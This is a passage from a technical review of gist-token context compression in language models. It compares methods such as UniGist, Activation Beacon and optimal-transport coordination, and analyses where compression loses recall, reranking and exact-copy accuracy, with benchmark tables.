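Training used about 4 billion tokens in three stages. The researchers first trained only the new tokens' embeddings, then all the weights, and finally all the weights again with larger batches. After the first stage, recall was zero no matter how many gist tokens were used, so training the embeddings alone did not enable the existing heads to store and retrieve the details. The table shows final-stage results for Llama-3.2-3B on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

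| Gist tokens per sentence | Compression ratio on the recall task | Recall | In-context learning | Questions about long texts | Citing sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1 | 100 | 68.2 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 98 | 64.6 | 33.5 | 22.9 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 96 | 63.2 | 33.4 | 20.9 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 46 | 71.2 | 34.5 | 18.1 |
| 1 | 17.8 | 3 | 32.8 | 33.9 | 17.9 |

Recall depends strongly on the number of gist tokens, but scores on questions about long texts barely change with it. Sentences in the recall task average about 18 tokens, and one gist token was almost never enough to keep the detail needed. Lack of space is unlikely to be the reason, because a single optimized vector can hold hundreds of tokens.

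With four gist tokens per sentence, the citation score fell by almost a third. Accuracy on ARC, a set of short science questions, fell from 59.2% to 54.6%. Tarasov and colleagues call the loss of performance insignificant, which understates it. The fixed rule for placing gist tokens also makes the model sensitive to punctuation. In one test, adding a period after each label nearly doubled the score, because without the period the gist tokens combined the label with the next question.

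### UniGist

Deng and colleagues changed how models learn to use gist tokens. Earlier methods, including AutoCompressors and the stronger Activation Beacon, train on one chunk of text at a time, and every token can attend to the uncompressed text before it in its chunk. The model can therefore predict most tokens well from nearby words, so training does little to teach it to use the gist tokens of earlier chunks.

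UniGist drops the chunks and trains on whole texts of 32,000 tokens in a single pass. It inserts a gist token after every $r$ ordinary tokens, usually four, and applies the same mask everywhere. The positions that token $z_t$ can attend to are

$$\mathcal{A}(z_t) = (S \cup G \cup W_t) \cap \{z_j \mid j \le t\}$$

where $S$ is a set of 128 extra tokens at the start that serve as attention sinks, $G$ contains all gist tokens, and $W_t$ is a moving window of about 128 ordinary tokens. Every token beyond the first window now depends on gist tokens for the older text, wherever it stands. The objective is again next-token prediction, on ordinary tokens only.

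A gist token can attend to the whole window and all earlier gist tokens, not just the four tokens before it, so several gist tokens can share the content of one phrase. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the cache holds 8,192 gist tokens, 128 sinks and about 128 recent tokens, a reduction by a factor of 3.9.

This mask is hard to compute efficiently on graphics processors, which handle attention in blocks of 64 or 128 tokens and save time only by skipping entire blocks. With a gist token after every fourth word, every block contains gist tokens. Deng and colleagues therefore move all gist tokens to the end of the sequence for the calculation and apply the mask using the tokens' original positions, so that blocks containing only distant ordinary tokens can be skipped.

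They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HELMET, a collection of tasks with long texts, at a compression ratio of 4.

| Method | Recall | In-context learning | Questions about long texts | Summaries | Average of six task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, original model | 99.3 | 81.8 | 43.5 | 28.9 | 63.9 |
| Full attention, trained on the same data as UniGist | 97.4 | 79.5 | 43.8 | 26.8 | 61.4 |
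| UniGist | 91.3 | 85.8 | 45.5 | 22.9 | 60.4 |
| Activation Beacon | 61.8 | 79.2 | 40.6 | 21.0 | 51.8 |
| AutoCompressors | 23.2 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 16.5 | 33.6 |
| First and recent tokens only | 18.6 | 36.0 | 33.1 | 12.2 | 31.1 |

UniGist averages only one point below the full-attention model trained on the same data, though 3.5 points below the original model. AutoCompressors barely improve on discarding the older text. UniGist's largest gain over Activation Beacon is in recall, which fits the explanation that training by chunks taught models to neglect distant gist tokens. However, the two methods also differ in their sink tokens and other details, and Deng and colleagues did not separately test the effect of removing chunks from training.

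UniGist shows that a model can learn to store content in evenly spaced gist tokens, without relying on natural boundaries in the text. In the SepLLM experiment, separators worked much better than every fourth token, but the model had not been trained with the mask, so it could use only what ordinary training had taught it to store at each position.

Window size affects how much the gist tokens learn. Deng and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with different window sizes and tested them on recall and on answering questions with retrieved documents. Both scores peaked at 128 tokens. The researchers suggest that a smaller window leaves too little local context for fluent prediction, while a larger one lets the model bypass the gist tokens by predicting from nearby words.

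## What gist tokens lose

Later tokens in a gist-trained model cannot attend to the source tokens, so any information the gist tokens fail to store is lost. In *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how this loss affects performance on many kinds of task. They first released their results in December 2024, and later work, including UniGist from much the same group, has changed some of what is known about these losses.

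### Gist tokens against full attention

The researchers continued training Llama-3.1-8B on 3 billion tokens of general text with several gist designs. The best design spread gist tokens evenly through each segment of 2,048 tokens and kept their keys and values in every layer. The table compares its results on HELMET tasks with those of a full-attention model that also had further training.

| Task | Full attention | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 |
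|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with retrieved documents | 61.7 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 55.4 |
| Questions about long texts | 42.3 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| In-context learning | 60.0 | 70.6 | 68.1 | 49.3 |
| Code | 65.7 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 59.2 |
| Summaries | 24.1 | 21.0 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Reranking documents | 38.5 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Recall | 91.0 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 13.8 |

Compression barely lowers scores on questions about long texts, which drop by only two points even at a ratio of 16. Recall scores fall by more than half at a ratio of 4. Scores on reranking, which requires the model to sort many documents by how well they answer a query, fall by about 40%. Deng and colleagues count summarization among the tasks that compression does not noticeably affect, but their own summarization scores fall by 13% at a ratio of 4 and by 31% at a ratio of 8.

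In-context learning improved by ten points at a compression ratio of 4, and UniGist later also scored above full attention on in-context learning. If a worked example matters mainly for its class, as in Gao and Gao's prompts, a gist token needs to keep very little of it. That would explain why compression doesn't hurt in-context learning, but not why it helps.

On shorter tests, the gist model at a ratio of 4 scored within about a point of full attention in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, it scored 59.2%, compared with 64.8% for full attention. Deng and colleagues point out that solutions to BBH problems often run to several hundred tokens, compared with dozens in the other tests. When a long solution crosses from one segment into the next, the model has to continue from a compressed version of its own reasoning.

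Most of these losses barely affect average prediction error. On mathematical texts, the gist model's perplexity was only about 0.1 higher than with full attention, because nearby words are enough to predict most tokens. Perplexity can also make a gist model appear better than the original if the average includes the gist tokens themselves, which are easy to predict. This happened with Tarasov and colleagues' model with eight gist tokens per sentence, which scored 7.2 on books, compared with 9.6 for the original model.

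### Errors at the start of a segment

Deng and colleagues identified three ways gist models fail and call the first "lost by the boundary". They averaged perplexity at each position within a segment, leaving out the first segment because no gist tokens come before it. Full attention had roughly the same perplexity at every position, while the gist models had higher perplexity on the first tokens of each segment.

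Answers are much less accurate when the model has to start them from gist tokens alone. The researchers tested this by cutting prompts to their last $k$ tokens and varying $k$. When $k$ is 3,072, the prompt fills one segment and half of the next, so the model can still read the last 1,024 tokens directly when it starts to answer. When $k$ is 4,096, the prompt ends at a segment boundary, and the model can read only gist tokens when it starts. Average accuracy on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge was 46% to 48% when prompts ended in the middle of a segment and 31% or 32% when they ended at a boundary. On longer prompts with other tasks, the averages were 44% to 48% and 31% to 34%, respectively.

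The question usually comes at the end of a prompt, so if the prompt ends at a boundary, the question probably remains only in compressed form. Losing details of the question could do far more damage than losing details of older text.

Keeping a moving window of ordinary tokens removes this failure. In *UniGist*, Deng and colleagues repeated the perplexity test on a model that always has a window of about 128 such tokens, and found almost the same error at every position, close to that of full attention. Because this model never has to predict a word from gist tokens alone, the result does not test whether its gist tokens store more.

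### Details that don't fit the theme

The second failure, "lost if surprise", is that unexpected details tend to disappear when gist tokens are scarce, while content that fits the theme of the text survives.

The training objective may explain why gist tokens lose specific details. Suppose a long report about a gala mentions that John's cloakroom number is 4471. Knowing that the text is about a gala might save 0.05 bits on each of the next 500 tokens, or 25 bits in total. Knowing the number saves about 13 bits, but only if the text repeats it. If one such number in a hundred comes up again, the average saving is 0.13 bits. Next-token prediction therefore rewards storing the theme far more than the number, even though a user may ask for the number. These figures are invented, but the imbalance should exist in most natural text.

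A user also can't easily notice the omission. *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, a 2026 survey of compression methods, lists this as a weakness of all compressed representations, since it is hard to tell which facts they preserve or, when an answer is wrong, where a fact was lost.

### Repeating a 32-digit identifier

The third failure, "lost along the way", appears when a model has to repeat a long string exactly. Deng and colleagues tested it with universally unique identifiers (UUIDs), which software uses to label records. A UUID has 32 digits with 16 possible values each, so it carries about $32 \times 4 = 128$ bits. By comparison, the sentiment of a review carries one bit, and a choice among four news topics carries two.

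The identifier is also harder to store because it has no redundancy. A gist token can lose the word "dreadful" from a bad review, and "boring" and "hated" will still indicate the sentiment. But if it loses one digit of an identifier, the other 31 don't help recover it, and a guess has only a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

The table shows how often the gist model repeated the beginning of an identifier without an error. The last column gives the expected rate if the model got each digit right 97% of the time, independently of the other digits.

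| Digits that must be correct | Gist model | At 97% per digit |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 77.3% | 78% |
| First 16 | 52.5% | 61% |
| All 32 | 38.2% | 38% |

The constant error rate fits the first and last rows well, so the gist model may have the same small chance of error at each digit, with longer strings failing more often because they have more digits. If anything, errors became rarer towards the end. Of the identifiers that were correct up to digit 8, 68% were still correct at digit 16. Of those correct up to digit 16, 73% were correct to the end, although that stretch is twice as long. The gist tokens had probably stored these identifiers best.

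Three uncompressed models behaved differently, scoring 82.6%, 97.5% and 100%. Each had the same score for 8 digits as for 32, so whenever a model got the first 8 digits right, it got the rest right too. We would expect this from attention heads that copy one token after another from the original text. Such a model can pick the wrong identifier, but it should not make a mistake halfway through the right one.

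### About three words per gist token

Deng and colleagues trained decoder probes to find out whether the digits were missing from the gist tokens or merely hard to extract. Each probe had to reconstruct the text that a gist token summarizes. The stronger probe was a full 8-billion-parameter model.

| Source tokens per gist token | Share reconstructed correctly | Correct tokens per gist token |
|---|---|---|
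| 4 | 77.3% | 3.1 |
| 8 | 39.9% | 3.2 |
| 16 | 19.3% | 3.1 |
| 32 | 10.0% | 3.2 |

The probe correctly recovers about three tokens from each gist token, whether the gist token stands for 4 tokens or 32. Deng and colleagues conclude that the gist tokens themselves are the bottleneck and that at high compression ratios they keep only a vague version of the text.

This probe could read three tokens after 2,000 steps of training, but a gist token may hold more. A weaker, single-layer probe recovered only about two tokens at a ratio of 4 and about one and a half at the other ratios. Gist tokens in this design can also attend to earlier text, so part of a phrase may be stored at a neighbouring gist token, where a probe that reads one gist token at a time would miss it.

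Deng and colleagues proposed two changes to training. One adds a small decoder that reconstructs the source tokens from the gist tokens, which rewards the model for storing exact wording. The other changes the loss to give more weight to tokens that depend on the compressed text and less to tokens the model can predict from nearby words. Each change improved results, and combining them worked best.

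### Training in chunks

The second of these changes fits an argument that Deng and colleagues later made in *UniGist*, that chunked training itself leads models to underuse gist tokens. They tested this in two ways on an already trained gist model.

The researchers first looked at where tokens attend. In textbooks, most tokens gave little attention to anything outside their own chunk. The same was true in an artificial task that required the model to find one fact among many similar ones. The relevant passage received little attention, while the start of each chunk received a lot, though it was often irrelevant. It may have served as an attention sink. The researchers then trained the model further on texts of 32,000 tokens and measured the loss at each position. The loss was higher at the start of a chunk but followed the pattern of full attention near the end.

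The loss curve does not by itself show that the model uses its gist tokens poorly. Even a model that used them very well would predict tokens better near the end of a chunk, because it has more ordinary text to read there. The curve does show that tokens late in a chunk can be predicted well without much help from gist tokens, so training has little error to correct there.

The better evidence comes from UniGist, which trains without chunks. At the same compression ratio of 4, it beat Activation Beacon, which trains on chunks of about 2,000 tokens, by almost 30 points on recall with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. With the 3-billion-parameter model, recall rose from 47.1 to 82.3, close to the 85.6 of full attention with comparable training. Other differences between the methods may account for part of these gains.

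The paper does not report accuracy by length of prefix, but its recall score implies a minimum for identifiers. The score averages four tasks, one of which tests recall of UUIDs, and UniGist reached 91.3 with the larger model. Even if it scored 100% on the other three tasks, it would need about 65% on UUIDs to reach that average, compared with 38.2% in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different versions of Llama and different prompts. Still, exact recall largely recovered with no increase in the number of gist tokens.

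Reranking performance recovered less fully. With the larger model, UniGist scored 45.5 and Activation Beacon 34.4, compared with 48.4 for full attention with the same training data and 55.1 for the original model. The further training lowered the score by 6.7 points, and compression lowered it by another 2.9.

### Gist tokens that read the same words

Another possible cause is that several gist tokens store the same information. The softmax divides each gist token's attention among the source tokens without accounting for where the other gist tokens attend. If one gist token attends to "gala", ten may do the same, while none attends to "4471".

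Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, studied the encoder design of Ge and colleagues, which places all its gist tokens after the text. They took 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and recorded how each gist token distributed its attention over the passage. These distributions were highly correlated. Some words received attention from many gist tokens and others from hardly any.

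This evidence covers only the last layer, averaged over its heads, so gist tokens could have gathered different content in earlier layers or through different heads. An attention sink would also produce high correlations, since all gist tokens would then attend to the same uninformative token.

Their repair replaces attention with a shared plan. Let $\Pi_{t,k}$ be the amount that source token $t$ sends to compressed vector $k$, and let $C_{t,k}$ be a cost that is low when the two are similar. The method solves

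$$\min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{t,k} \Pi_{t,k}\, C_{t,k} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \Pi_{t,k} = \rho_t, \qquad \sum_t \Pi_{t,k} = \frac{1}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of compressed vectors and $\rho_t$ is the importance of source token $t$. With four equally important tokens and two vectors, each token has to send 0.25 and each vector has to receive 0.5. Both vectors cannot fill up on the same two words, because those words have only 0.5 to give between them. The model learns $\rho_t$, however, so it can still assign almost no importance to an unexpected detail.

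The method also uses all layers of an unmodified language model, because Ye and colleagues found that the last layer was the worst single layer to compress from. They trained the method and those they compared it with on question answering, at a compression ratio of 4. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, while exact match requires the same words.

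| Measure | Uncompressed text | Ge and colleagues' design | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1, six datasets used in training | 66.7 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| Average F1, six other datasets | 59.4 | 38.9 | 51.0 |
| Exact match on SQuAD | 71.9 | 36.8 | 51.4 |

The repair appears to eliminate the loss from compression in the first row, but not in the other two. On unfamiliar datasets, the model was still 8 points behind, and on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from the paragraph, its rate of exact answers was 20 points lower. The uncompressed baseline is also weaker than it could be, because it learned the task only through a few added vectors. On one dataset, even the old compressor scored higher.

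Coordination accounts for only part of the improvement. Replacing the shared plan with ordinary attention over nearby words lowered average F1 by 4.6 points, and using only the last layer lowered it by 17.2.

Ye and colleagues trained a small decoder from scratch to reconstruct passages from the compressed vectors of the 3-billion-parameter model, though they did not test recall of long strings. The average loss per token was 0.64 nats with their method and 4.29 with the older design, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 53% and 1.4% for the correct token. That is a large improvement, but 53% per token is still far too low to copy an identifier reliably.

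Much of the detail missing from the older design's results may be due to what the compressor was trained to do, rather than to how its gist tokens divide up the text. Ge and colleagues originally trained it to reproduce its input, and it could then restore texts of about 300 tokens almost perfectly from 128 vectors, though at a milder compression ratio of about 2.3. Ye and colleagues trained every method on next-token prediction and then on questions, apparently without training it to reproduce its input.

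### Too few gist tokens or poor training

These results bear on whether gist tokens lose detail because there are too few of them or because training doesn't teach them to keep it. Raw storage is not the limit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the keys and values of one gist token contain 65,536 numbers, or about a million bits at 16 bits each, while specifying four source tokens takes about 68 bits and specifying 32 takes about 544.

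Having too few gist tokens could still matter if a model can write only a few words into each one in a single pass. Several results are consistent with such a limit. Recall fell steadily as Deng and colleagues raised the compression ratio, and their probe recovered about three tokens per gist token at every ratio. In Tarasov and colleagues' tests, recall also collapsed when each gist token had to cover more text. Better methods have the same weakness. With Ye and colleagues' repair, average F1 fell from 66.6 at a ratio of 4 to 58.7 at 8 and 52.5 at 16.

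A model can lose information even with one gist token for every source token, so the number of gist tokens does not fully explain the loss. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (Petrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemma 2 2B, using the original design of Mu and colleagues, which places all gist tokens after the text. The design worked for instructions of about 20 tokens, even with only one gist token for every ten source tokens. On passages that averaged 163 tokens or more, it did noticeably worse than full attention even with one gist token per source token. On two of the five sets of passages, its performance was close to that of a model that had never seen the passage.

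Simple averaging worked better than gist tokens. The researchers replaced each group of two, five or ten neighbouring activations with its average, which requires no learning, and then fine-tuned the model to read the result. On three of the datasets, the model made about half as many errors with averaging as with gist tokens. So the shortened set of activations could hold the information, and the model could learn to read it, but it had not learned to collect that information in the gist tokens.

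Petrov and colleagues suggest three reasons. Copying into a gist token takes an extra attention step, so content reaches later tokens one layer later than it normally would. The same weights have to learn both to compress text and to answer questions about it. And gist tokens at the end of a long passage each have to attend to their own part of it without any guidance. Correcting the delay alone barely helped. A version that also used separate weights for compression and spread the gist tokens through the text outperformed both the original design and averaging. They trained for at most three passes over each dataset, so longer training might have overcome some of these obstacles.

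Deng and colleagues found similar evidence in their 2024 comparison. When they put the gist tokens at the end of each segment instead of spreading them out, recall was 13.1 at a ratio of 16 and 14.2 at a ratio of 4. Having four times as many gist tokens raised recall by only about one point, so the model was hardly using the extra ones.

At a ratio of 4, most of the loss comes from training and design. With the same number of gist tokens, recall was 40.6 in the 2024 comparison, 61.8 for Activation Beacon with more training, and 91.3 for UniGist. The evidence is less clear at higher ratios. In Tarasov and colleagues' experiments, further training raised recall from 30% to 46% at nine source tokens per gist token, but only from 1% to 3% at eighteen, with each figure based on 100 examples. The UniGist paper reports memory and speed at a ratio of 8 but not accuracy, so it is unknown whether training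 without chunks would also preserve identifiers when each gist token has to hold twice as much.
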